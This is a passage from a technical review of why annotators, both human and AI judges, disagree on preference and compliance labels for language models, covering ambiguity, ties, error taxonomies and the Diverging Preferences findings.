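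Even on whether a response complied, a question that has a right answer, the majority was not always right. An AI judge voted five times on each response. When only one of the five votes was for non-compliance, the human annotation was also non-compliance 55% of the time, and when two were, about 60% of the time. Each group had only about 38 responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a project that used majority vote would have replaced many correct labels with wrong ones.

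Legal compliance leaves more room for judgement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), specialists in regulation rated from 1 to 5 how likely excerpts were to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which the paper attributes to the likely subjectivity of legal judgements. Much of the variation came from two annotators, one generally stricter than the rest and the other more lenient. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786, but they could both have been applying the law in good faith, so the higher figure doesn't show that either was mistaken. AI judges also vary in strictness. In *SpecEval* (2025), which scored models against the published specifications of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest.

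AI judges agreed less about the Model Spec itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models from that year judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the principles rather than oversights. One open question was whether a response that deliberately gives only part of the information breaks the rule about being factual. Newer models may agree more, but reading the text more carefully can't settle a question it doesn't answer.

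*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares people and language models that label conversations against the same detailed definitions. The people tended to rely on intuition instead of the written rules, and they often chose a single category where several applied. The models followed the text more closely, and most of their remaining disagreements arose where more than one provision applied and the text didn't settle what to assume about the user's intent. So a careful model's dissent may mean that the rule needs rewriting, but a person may have dissented because they answered from their own view.

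### Predicting and testing subjectivity

Knowing in advance which items people will see differently could save a project effort. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to flag arguments for which people may reasonably name different underlying values. Models trained to flag subjectivity directly did better than models that predicted the values first and inferred subjectivity from them. A project could send flagged items to more annotators and ask for their personal views. But a model trained on recorded disagreement will also learn from annotators' mistakes, unless someone removes them first.

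Besides predicting that people will disagree, it is necessary to know why. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where an item lacks information and so allows several readings, from what it calls polyphony, where the meaning is clear but people hold different valid views. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. A clarifying question can help with an unclear prompt but won't resolve polyphony.

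Khurana and colleagues propose seven requirements for models meant to reflect a range of judgements, and look at how 64 papers tested such models.

| What the model should do | How the papers tested it |
|---|---|
| Recognize that an item is subjective | As a yes-or-no or graded prediction |
| Recognize whether it is ambiguous, polyphonic or both | No paper tested this explicitly |
| Recognize why it is subjective | One paper tested this explicitly |
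| Predict people's judgements accurately | The most common test |
| Match how common each opinion is | Mainly by comparing predicted and actual distributions |
| Represent all perspectives, including minority ones | Mostly by comparing results across demographic groups |
| Convey the range of views without overloading the user | No paper tested this |

The search was not exhaustive, and a single author classified each paper, so the table is a rough guide. The gaps in the second and third rows matter most for telling error from disagreement. A model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split may have learned that people hold different values, that the question was unclear, or that a false statement is easy to miss. It would score equally well on most of the tests in all three cases.

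### Whether detailed instructions only hide disagreement

Detailed instructions can produce agreement without producing good labels. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television shows by level of violence and concentrated on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argue against detailed guidelines in general.

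Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports part of this objection. They assigned annotators to groups at random, so those with guidelines probably held about as wide a range of opinions on the posts as those without. The 94% agreement among annotators with guidelines shows that they could apply the same text, not that they agreed about what is hateful. Likewise, if a developer tells annotators to favor short answers and they do, the preference labels aren't evidence that people like short answers.

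But the objection doesn't show that developers should avoid written rules. A company that wants its chatbot never to give unsafe food advice has good reason to impose that standard, even if some users would accept the risk for a more thorough answer. A written rule also gives outsiders a text to dispute, as Röttger and colleagues note, though they warn that choosing the rule can shut out minority views. A majority vote can shut out the same views, and it leaves no written rule to dispute.

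Kraus and Kroll advise reducing noise without trying to define everything. They recommend clear tasks, practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study to check whether each disagreement came from the task design, an unclear instruction or a personal judgement. They also suggest recruiting annotators who resemble the eventual users. For vague concepts, they would rely on people's ordinary understanding, because rigid rules can distort it.

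A preference project can apply this by asking about accuracy and preference separately. For the rice pair, it could give annotators the official guidance and ask whether either response contains a false statement, then ask which response they would rather receive. A wrong answer to the first question is an error, but a dissenting answer to the second usually isn't. The extra question takes time, and asking about accuracy first may lead annotators to give it more weight. The project could measure that effect by asking some annotators only the second question and comparing their choices with the others'.

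## Ambiguity in the prompt and in the compared responses

Even with good instructions, annotators can disagree about an item because the item is unclear. The user may have left something out of the prompt, or the responses may be close in quality. Neither cause involves an error or a difference in values.

### Three ways an unclear item splits a panel

Some prompts have two readings. Suppose a user asks how long a football game lasts, and response A says 60 minutes while response B says 90. An annotator who thinks of American football picks A, and one who thinks of soccer picks B. Each chose the right answer to the question they think the user asked. A chatbot could ask which sport the user means, but Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators who judge a single turn prefer a complete answer based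 on a guess. They let simulated users answer the clarifying question, then labelled responses by whether each user ended up with the answer they wanted. Models trained on these labels scored 4–5% better at giving each user the expected answer than models trained on ordinary labels.

In other pairs, the responses are so alike that annotators who have to pick one will choose almost at random. An example is "Cool the rice quickly and eat it within a day" and "Eat the rice within a day, and cool it quickly". If five annotators each chose at random with equal odds, they would split 3 to 2 about 63% of the time, split 4 to 1 about 31% of the time, and all agree about 6% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce a majority of at least 4 to 1, which looks like a real preference, more than a third of the time.

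Two good responses can also serve different users, even when the prompt is clearly worded. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the example of a request for an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class, and the other covers the topping's economic benefits, which suits a student entering a business competition. Annotators who picture different students will choose different essays, though they might agree completely if they knew which student was asking.

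Open-ended requests like this one are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o sort 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test language models. It classed 76% as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information, but under 2% as ambiguous, meaning they had several interpretations. A prompt could fall into more than one category, and the figures don't measure how often annotators disagreed.

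### How reward models handle contested items

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on items of these kinds in *Beyond the Binary*. Three annotators classified 150 items, 25 from each of six preference datasets, by whether the prompt allows several right answers and whether the two responses are paraphrases of each other. By majority vote, 106 prompts allowed several right answers and 26 pairs were paraphrases.

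The annotators then estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response, and the researchers averaged the three estimates. Padmakumar and colleagues consider this more reliable than asking the three annotators for their own preferences, but it measures what annotators believe about other people. The correlation between the estimates and a popular open reward model's predictions was 0.80 for prompts with a single right answer and 0.57 for prompts with several.

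Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that reward models also do poorly on paraphrases, but their figures don't support this. The correlation was 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.64 for other pairs, and the model's average error was smaller on the paraphrases. The smaller error isn't surprising, because a reward model that gives two near-identical responses near-identical scores will correctly predict an even split.

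Their remedy changes the training penalty. A language model, Llama 3 70B, judges each training pair ten times, and the researchers turn the result into a margin:

m = |k − 5| / 5

Here k is the number of the ten judgements that favor one particular response. A 10–0 result gives a margin of 1, 7–3 gives 0.4, and 5–5 gives 0. Training subtracts the margin from the score gap before calculating the penalty. If the labelled response scores 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31 with a margin of 0 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart where the simulated judges agree.

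With the margin, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several right answers and stayed at 0.80 on the others. On the two datasets that the reward model had not trained on, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49. It fell slightly on two of the six datasets, but each dataset has only 25 items, so changes of that size mean little.

The margin does not help catch annotation errors and can worsen their effect, because it depends on how lopsided the ten simulated judgements are, not on which response they favor. If an annotator clicks B by mistake and all ten judgements favor A, the margin is 1, and training pushes the reward model towards B harder than it would without the margin.

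Later work has tried to represent the split more directly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, excluding tie labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that produces a spread of scores instead of a single number. The scores more often form separate clusters as human disagreement about a response grows.

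*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, includes a set of prompts with several valid answers. For a request such as "name a fruit", a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped the set's 102 items because they didn't fit the study's format, which has a single winning response.

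*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports preferences from 25 annotators on each of 500 response pairs, all for open-ended prompts. Reward models matched the average human preference less well on pairs of similar quality and on pairs that annotators disagreed on. Part of the drop on similar pairs may be statistical, because correlations tend to shrink when the items compared hardly differ.

### Telling annotators who is asking

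If annotators disagree because they picture different users, telling them who the user is should reduce the disagreement. Clear evidence that resolving ambiguity has this effect comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), nine annotators judged sentence pairs that allow more than one reading. Two said "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car", and seven said it leaves the matter open. When the researchers replaced "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried", all nine said it leaves the matter open, and with "I'm sorry to share that", all nine said it is a contradiction. Across the ambiguous pairs, such rewrites raised agreement (Fleiss' kappa) from 0.12 to 0.67.

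Pitis and colleagues apply the same idea to preferences. They note that annotators typically agree on only about 65% of ordinary comparisons, and propose specifying the context before asking which response is better. To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 items that pair each context with another that reverses the preference, as with the two pizza essays. In a small blind check, people's choices matched the intended answer 97% of the time when the context was a criterion and 95% when it was a short scenario.

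The rise from 65% to 95% or more overstates how much context helps with ordinary items, because Pitis and colleagues designed the new items so that people would agree once they knew the context. They acknowledge that this made the items rather easy.

Without the context, models of the time chose the intended response about half the time, as the design guarantees. With it, GPT-4 Turbo reached 90% on criteria and 75% on scenarios, and a reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 98% and 96%. But models sometimes ignored the context, and several still mostly favored good responses when told to favor bad ones. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for the same weakness by reversing the example preferences that a reward model is given and measuring how often its choice reverses too.

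Pitis and colleagues also show that a reward model can go wrong in two ways, by misestimating what a given user would prefer or by misestimating who is likely to be asking. Suppose seven in ten people who request the pizza essay are in the nutrition class. The nutritional essay is 2 points better for them and 2 points worse for the business students. The average gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.8 in favor of the nutritional essay. A reward model that scores both groups' preferences correctly but puts the nutrition class at only four in ten gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2, or −0.4, and ranks the wrong essay higher. Annotators who picture the wrong mix of users make the same kind of error, even if they judge both essays correctly for each group.

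Malaviya and colleagues ran the added-context test on real prompts and got weaker results. Three annotators judged each of 100 items for each of three pairs of models. Some annotators saw only the prompt, such as "Is coffee good for you?" Others also saw follow-up questions with answers, for example, that the user has hypertension. When annotators saw the context but the responses stayed the same, the share of labels matching the majority rose by 3 to 5 points, from 66–71% to 71–75%. No gain was statistically significant.

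Even the higher scores are not far from chance. Three annotators choosing at random would average 75% on this measure if they never chose a tie, and 63% if they chose a tie as often as either response. The annotators with context also had to check each response against every follow-up answer before choosing, and this checking may explain some of the gain. Five AI judges gained more from the context, 8 to 11 points.

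A disagreement that disappears once annotators know the user's purpose probably came from different readings, but it could have come from an error. An annotator who misread a clear prompt will also change their label when told what the user wants. Liu, Wu and colleagues guarded against this by asking annotators whether each reading was a possible meaning of the original sentence, and including a decoy among the readings. Annotators accepted the genuine readings 97% of the time and the decoys 47% of the time.

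Context can also remove differences of taste. Pitis and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, the context could name the preferred response. Telling annotators that the user wants a short answer about rice would end the dispute between brevity and detail, but only by replacing their taste with an instruction. To test whether annotators disagree because they read the prompt differently, a project should state what the user is trying to do and leave out how long an answer the user likes. Malaviya and colleagues' follow-up questions could cover length and level of detail, so they may have removed some differences of taste as well.

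Persistent disagreement between annotators may come from taste, values, error, or responses too similar to tell apart. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three doctoral students judge responses against written criteria, and still discarded 15% of items because the students' preferences conflicted. Those items were worth sending back to the students to find out why they disagreed.

### Finding ambiguity in the text itself

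Projects can't rerun every contested item with added context, so it would help to detect ambiguity from the text alone. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue for doing this in natural language inference. "John likes Mary" can be consistent with "John doesn't know Mary" if John admires her from afar, as fans admire a celebrity, though most people would call the two sentences contradictory. They reason that disagreements caused by vague guidelines or annotators' habits need checking before anyone treats them as meaningful, whereas ambiguity is a property of the text and doesn't depend on who labels it.

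They propose a system that decides whether a pair of sentences is ambiguous, identifies the type of ambiguity, writes out each reading, and labels each reading separately. They have not built the system or a dataset to train it.

Jayaweera and Dorr also hold that ambiguity can serve as evidence of real differences in interpretation without outside supervision. That seems too strong, because people don't fully agree on what is ambiguous. When four of the validators in Liu, Wu and colleagues' study marked which labels could apply to the same 50 sentence pairs, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.44 and 0.65, depending on the label.

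The proposal carries over well to the football question, because a detector could find the two readings and the project could collect labels for each. The proposal would help less with the pizza essay, because the request has one meaning and there is no fixed list of people who might make it. If Malaviya and colleagues' figures are roughly right, far more preference prompts resemble the pizza essay than the football question. Fixing the reading also resolves less disagreement in preference labeling, because annotators who agree on what a user asked can still want different answers.

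### When annotators have to choose

Many preference projects give annotators no way to report that an item is unclear. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), annotation guidelines usually rule out ties, which has probably pushed the data towards the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that one response always wins.

An annotator who sees no difference then has to guess or pick the longer response, as the two undecided annotators did with the rice answers. If the project collects only one label per item, its reward model learns to score one of two paraphrases higher.

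Forced choice also discards useful information. Dhar (1997) argued that people are more likely to put off a decision when the options are similarly attractive. Ties follow the same pattern in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21% between closely matched models, and fewer ties as the gap between models grew.

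The case against allowing ties is that some annotators overuse them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 26%, and those who used more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that too many ties hide differences in quality. But an annotator who honestly reports a tie will also disagree with a consensus made up mostly of people who picked a side. A simulation in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) is a stronger reason for caution. When simulated observers declared no preference for any difference below a threshold, the estimates became more precise but understated real differences.

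Even when annotators can choose a tie, some of their preferences are close to chance. Annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could answer "about the same", but when they judged the same items again three days later, they chose the same response only 59% of the time if they had first called it slightly better, and 74% of the time if they had called it much better. This comparison rests on just 75 judgements.

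A single tie button also lumps different problems together. The instructions for the *Aya Model* (2024) offered "Both good", "Both bad" and "Incomprehensible prompt", and told annotators to use ties sparingly. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates a tie from "Both bad / cannot judge". Neither has an option for "it depends who is asking". An annotator who would give one pizza essay to the nutrition student and the other to the business student can only guess or record a tie, which would look the same as a tie between two paraphrases. If the developer counts ties as half a vote for each response, both items train the reward model to score the two responses equally. That is correct for the paraphrases, since the chatbot can give either one, but for the essays it hides two strong preferences, and the chatbot would do better to ask what the essay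 is for.

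## Classifications of the sources of disagreement

An unclear item is only one reason annotators disagree. Researchers have compiled several lists of reasons, which differ most over which reasons count as error. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in preference data into ten categories, and Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response, but most lists come from narrower tasks, such as marking the names in a news story or deciding whether a tweet is offensive.

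### Item, task and annotator

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, start from the triangle of reference, a 1923 diagram that connects a sign, the thing it refers to and the person interpreting it. In annotation these are the item, the available labels and the annotator, and a problem with any of them can cause disagreement. They asked annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. In one sentence, patients given gadolinium agents "show signs of" a fibrotic disease, and some annotators chose "cause" while others chose "side effect". Experts couldn't reliably tell the two relations apart in a sentence either, so the disagreement came from the labels, and neither answer was an error.

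Aroyo and Welty look for error in an annotator's whole record. They set aside the least clear sentences, then flag annotators who regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other individual. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality annotators. If this rule were applied to preference labels, an annotator who likes short answers would not be flagged as long as a few colleagues shared that preference, but could be flagged as careless if nobody else on the project did. The rule would also miss a single misclick by a good annotator.

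Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, use the same triangle to organize ten causes of disagreement. Five concern the meaning of the sentences, three concern gaps in the guidelines, and two concern annotators' behavior. None is specifically for slips. In one item, the first sentence says that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the second repeats this but adds "said the report". Strictly, the second doesn't follow, because the first mentions no report, but 97 of 100 annotators said it did. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people can easily ignore such additions if they aren't paying enough attention or aren't attuned to them. The category "annotator behavior" covers this item whether those 97 annotators all made the same error or applied a sensible, looser standard.

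*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell et al., 2021) names three sources of disagreement: differences between people, characteristics of the item, and context, meaning the moment of judging. Context covers attention slips as well as cases where the same person answers differently on another day. Basile and colleagues assume a well-designed task, so they have no category for bad instructions. They oppose removing annotation noise from datasets.

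In *From Dissonance to Insights*, a study of legal annotation, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) combined the earlier schemes into one and had to split a category that included both attention slips and changes over time. They moved the slips to "noise", alongside faults in the annotation software, and kept a separate category for the changes, for example in a person's behavior or in case law.

### Schemes that name error

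Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, separate noise from disagreement that is intrinsic to a task. Noise includes annotators' slips, interface problems and badly designed sets of labels. For example, LabelMe, a collection of photographs, has eight categories, among them "street", "tall building" and "inside city", and many photographs fit all three. The majority vote matched the gold label for 77% of photographs, and for 95% after the researchers merged the eight categories into three, so most of the apparent mistakes came from the overlapping categories.

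Uma and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity from item difficulty. An ambiguous phrase has two or more clear readings, whereas a difficult item has one right answer that is hard to make out, such as the animal in a tiny, blurred photograph. An annotator who labels a deer in such a photograph as a horse is wrong, but may not have been careless. Uma and colleagues discuss subjectivity only briefly, "for completeness", because none of their six datasets involves it, but a preference project needs to consider it more fully.

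The share of disagreements caused by error varies across annotation projects. In OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which annotators marked expressions that refer to the same thing, annotator error accounts for 25% of disagreements, limits of the interface and annotation scheme for 43%, and ambiguity for 31%. In other projects, error accounts for 15% of all disagreements and 30% of those on difficult items.

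*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) attributes most annotator disagreement about offensive language in tweets to subjectivity. A linguist examined 2,574 tweets on which five annotators had split 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, and assigned each a main cause. Subjectivity accounted for 66%, ambiguity (such as sarcasm or metaphor) for 20%, missing information for 14%, and sloppy annotation for 0.5% (12 tweets).

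That last figure is probably too low. Sandri and colleagues note that the project that collected the labels had already screened out low-quality annotators. The method also makes errors hard to detect. The linguist counted an annotation as sloppy when the label was clearly wrong for the tweet, and could infer personal bias from a divisive topic without knowing anything about the annotators. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on a tweet about Donald Trump, the linguist would probably have attributed the disagreement to subjectivity. The 12 tweets therefore cover only the errors that were visible from the text, and the number of other errors is unknown.

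### Two schemes from 2026

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, sorts the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors include poor-quality text, ambiguous language and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. Task factors include vague instructions, the interface, the rating scale, the order of items and tiring working conditions. Annotator factors include personality and moral values, group characteristics such as age and politics, and inconsistent behavior, such as choosing labels to maximize pay. Xu and Jurgens caution that group membership does not reliably predict how an individual will label.

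They also mark each source as systematic or random, because a model can learn systematic variation but can only treat random variation as noise. This distinction helps decide what a model can predict, but it doesn't show which labels are mistaken. If annotators regularly skim long answers and overlook false statements, a model could learn the pattern in their labels, but those labels are still factually wrong. Conversely, an annotator who has to choose between two paraphrases may pick at random without making a mistake.

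Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, focus on what a project should do about each source of disagreement. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and identified five sources with different remedies.

| Source | Definition | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or filter them out |
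| Ambiguity | The instructions don't contain enough information to determine the label | Improve the instructions or refine the set of labels |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information to determine the label | Process the data again or filter it |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions or refine the set of labels |
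| Identity | The annotator doesn't belong to the population the project wants | Filter annotators |

Identity is unusual among the categories because it can make a careful, reasonable label unsuitable. Harvey and colleagues give the example of an AI-generated label in a task meant to collect human preferences.

Choosing the wrong remedy can harm annotators as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated low agreement as annotator error, rejected large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, the replacements would disagree too. Harvey and colleagues therefore advise finding the source of disagreement first. They suggest adding a button for "this item cannot be annotated" to help separate ambiguity from impossibility, and asking the same annotator again to help separate ambiguity from subjectivity. The study did not test the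 diagnoses or the remedies on a live project.

The remedy for subjectivity suits prescriptive annotation, but in a project meant to collect people's own preferences, it would replace those preferences.

| Scheme | Sources of disagreement | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and Welty | Item, available labels, annotator | Persistent disagreement with the crowd and with every other annotator |
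| Basile and colleagues | Differences between people, item, moment of judging | No separate category; slips belong to the moment of judging |
| Uma and colleagues | Error and interface, annotation scheme, ambiguity, item difficulty, subjectivity | Annotators' slips; interface and scheme faults are also noise |
| Jiang and de Marneffe | Sentence meaning, guidelines, annotator behavior | No separate category |
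| Sandri and colleagues | Sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information, subjectivity | Careless labels that are clearly wrong for the item |
| Xu and Jurgens | Data, task and annotator factors, systematic or random | One of the annotator factors |
| Harvey and colleagues | Error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity, identity | Failure to follow the instructions |

### The rice item under three schemes

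The five annotators who judged the rice answers split 3 to 2 for several reasons. Three of the schemes would most naturally classify each reason as follows.

| Reason | Uma and colleagues | Xu and Jurgens | Harvey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the wrong button | Error | Annotator, random | Error |
| Overlooked the four-hour figure | Error | Annotator, systematic if people regularly miss such figures | Error, if the instructions asked for accuracy |
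| Saw the figure but valued detail | Subjectivity | Annotator, systematic | Error if the instructions put safety first, otherwise subjectivity |
| Likes short answers | Subjectivity | Annotator, systematic | Subjectivity |
| User didn't say how much detail they wanted | Item difficulty, though the fit is poor | Data | Impossibility |

The schemes classify the misclick and the preference for brevity the same way, but they differ on the annotator who saw the four hours and still chose B. This is a difference of opinion under Uma and colleagues' categories, but it can be an error that calls for retraining under Harvey and colleagues' definition, depending on what the instructions said.

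The user's unstated wish is harder to classify. Uma and colleagues' "item difficulty" doesn't fit well, because it assumes one right answer that is hard to find, and the prompt doesn't determine an ideal length. Harvey and colleagues would call this "impossibility" and suggest reprocessing the data or filtering it. Adding the user's purpose to the prompt would be one way to reprocess it. Filtering out the item would also discard two clear expressions of taste. The word "ambiguity" can also mislead here, since in Harvey and colleagues' scheme it refers to the project's instructions and in most of the others to the text.

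If an assessor using Sandri and colleagues' method saw only the two answers and the 3 to 2 split, they would probably label the disagreement "subjectivity" because one answer is short and the other long. That label fits part of the disagreement but doesn't account for the misclick that decided the vote.

### Whether assessors agree on the cause

A scheme is useful for cleaning data only if different people using it reach the same conclusions. Sandri and colleagues had a second linguist classify 200 of the tweets. Working from written guidelines, the two linguists reached a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.591. If that figure covers the four main categories, and both linguists used each category about as often as it appears in the full set, they gave the same cause for roughly 79% of the tweets.

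*Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for labelling names as people, places, organizations or miscellaneous, a task that sounds more objective. Its assessors sorted disagreements into text ambiguity, changes in the guidelines and annotator error. Two assessors reached a kappa of 0.617 on 50 English cases. The assessors found it hardest to decide whether an annotator lacked background knowledge, which counted as error, or the text lacked context, which counted as ambiguity. For example, "William Hill" can be a businessman or the bookmaker he founded, and a reader who knows only one of them may not realize the name is ambiguous.

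Preference labels raise the same difficulty. Suppose an annotator reads the four-hour figure carefully but doesn't know the official limit. One assessor could blame the annotator for not checking, while another could blame the project for not supplying the guidance, and they would recommend different remedies.

Peng and colleagues found that annotator error accounted for 10.5% of sampled disagreements in English, 41.5% in Danish and 67.2% in Bavarian, but these shares depend heavily on which labels were compared. The English and Danish figures come from comparing different published versions of the same dataset, and changes in the guidelines explain most of those disagreements. The Bavarian figure comes from comparing two people's independent labels before anyone had reconciled them, which is closer to preference data.

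If we leave out the guideline changes, error accounts for 21 of 40 disagreements in English (53%), 49 of 56 in Danish (88%) and 43 of 53 in Bavarian (81%), so Danish now has a higher share than Bavarian. These samples are small, and a single linguist assessed each language. Many of the Bavarian "errors" would be acceptable under some versions of the English guidelines. For example, when someone is going to Edeka, a supermarket chain, labeling it a place rather than an organization, or the reverse, is an error only because the Bavarian guidelines specify which label to use.

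Xu and colleagues tested a suspected cause of disagreement by checking whether agreement was lower where the cause was present, which doesn't depend on an assessor's verdict. Two human rights lawyers marked the facts relevant to each of 76 allegations in cases before the European Court of Human Rights, and their average kappa was only 0.24. The lawyers had complained that they weren't told which allegations were the main ones. Kappa averaged 0.09 on allegations missing from the court's database, which are probably the subsidiary ones, and 0.28 on the rest.

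The same test did not support ambiguity as a cause. Xu and colleagues expected the lawyers to disagree more on cases where the judges had split, but the lawyers agreed more on those cases, with an average kappa of 0.34 against 0.22. They suggest that the law may have settled since those judgments. That is possible, but explanations like this also make it easy to keep believing in a suspected cause despite contrary evidence.

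### Causes that overlap

Some of the assessors' disagreement probably arises because a single case can have several causes. About 40% of Sandri and colleagues' tweets received more than one category, most often subjectivity together with missing information. The paper's frequency figures count only the first category, so two linguists who saw the same two causes but ranked them differently could appear to disagree.

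One disagreement can also produce another. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, has a "conditional" category for disagreements that follow from an earlier one. Its other categories are error, cases where the differing answers are all correct, and cases that fit none of these. *ToxiREX* reports that the sorting was often difficult, because understanding one disagreement required understanding the others. In the rice item, a dispute about which answer is better may follow entirely from a dispute about whether the user wanted a quick number, in which case counting both as differences in taste would count one difference twice.

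Causes also interact. Xu and Jurgens point out that a text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. For the rice pair, a question about false statements has a definite answer, but "Which response is better?" does not. You can't always tell the cause of a disagreement from the item alone, so a project that changes its question should classify its disagreements again.

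The amount of disagreement does not identify its source. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, compared three datasets and found that similar overall disagreement can come from quite different annotator behavior. Some annotators apply emotion labels more broadly than others, some draw the boundary between two emotions differently, and an annotator who abstains can look like one who disagrees. Recording only the share of votes for each label loses these patterns. A preference dataset that records "60% chose B" has the same limitation.

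With agreement this low, it would be rash to delete a preference label because one assessor called it an error. A project could instead have two assessors independently classify each dissenting label, allow more than one cause per label, and remove the label only if both name error and can point to what the annotator got wrong. This would leave some mistakes in the data, including most misclicks, because a wrong click on a contestable item leaves no evidence in the text.

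## Where annotators diverge in language model preference data

The main evidence on why annotators disagree about preference labels comes from *Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined items where annotators picked opposite responses. They concluded that most of these disagreements come from personal preferences, not annotator error. Their data show that disagreement is common and usually has an identifiable possible cause, but are much weaker evidence of how many labels are mistakes.

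### How often annotators pick opposite responses

Zhang and colleagues used two existing datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 items. They either picked the better response and marked it as significantly or slightly better, or called a tie. The 189 annotators came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for online tasks.

In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 items. The annotators came from a pool of roughly 1,000 people in the United States, recruited through the data company Scale AI. They scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and never compared the responses directly. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one response's score from the other's, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also restored the items with high disagreement, which the public version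 of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

An item counts as diverging if annotators favored opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. A 3 to 2 split over the rice answers would count if one of the five annotators called their choice significantly better, but not if all five called theirs only slightly better. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of HelpSteer2 items diverge.

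Significant preferences on both sides are rarer, at 11% of MultiPref items and 15% of HelpSteer2 items. So in about seven in ten of MultiPref's diverging items, at least one side had only a slight preference. Repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that slight preferences can be close to chance. MultiPref's annotators could mark a tie instead of guessing. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), ties make up about 26% of the annotations in a version of the dataset filtered by length.

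Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a five-point scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", ratings at opposite ends receive 16 times the penalty of ratings one point apart. The kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

These figures could reflect a lot of annotator error or very little. If every item had a right answer and each annotator independently picked the wrong one 10% of the time, a panel of four would contain at least one dissenter on 34% of items, close to MultiPref's 39%. This calculation ignores ties and strength of preference, but it shows why Zhang and colleagues had to look at the items themselves.

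### Ten causes

They drew up their list of causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging items in each dataset. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new items from each. An item could have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
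| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or a series of headings on two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, only one of which mentions the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
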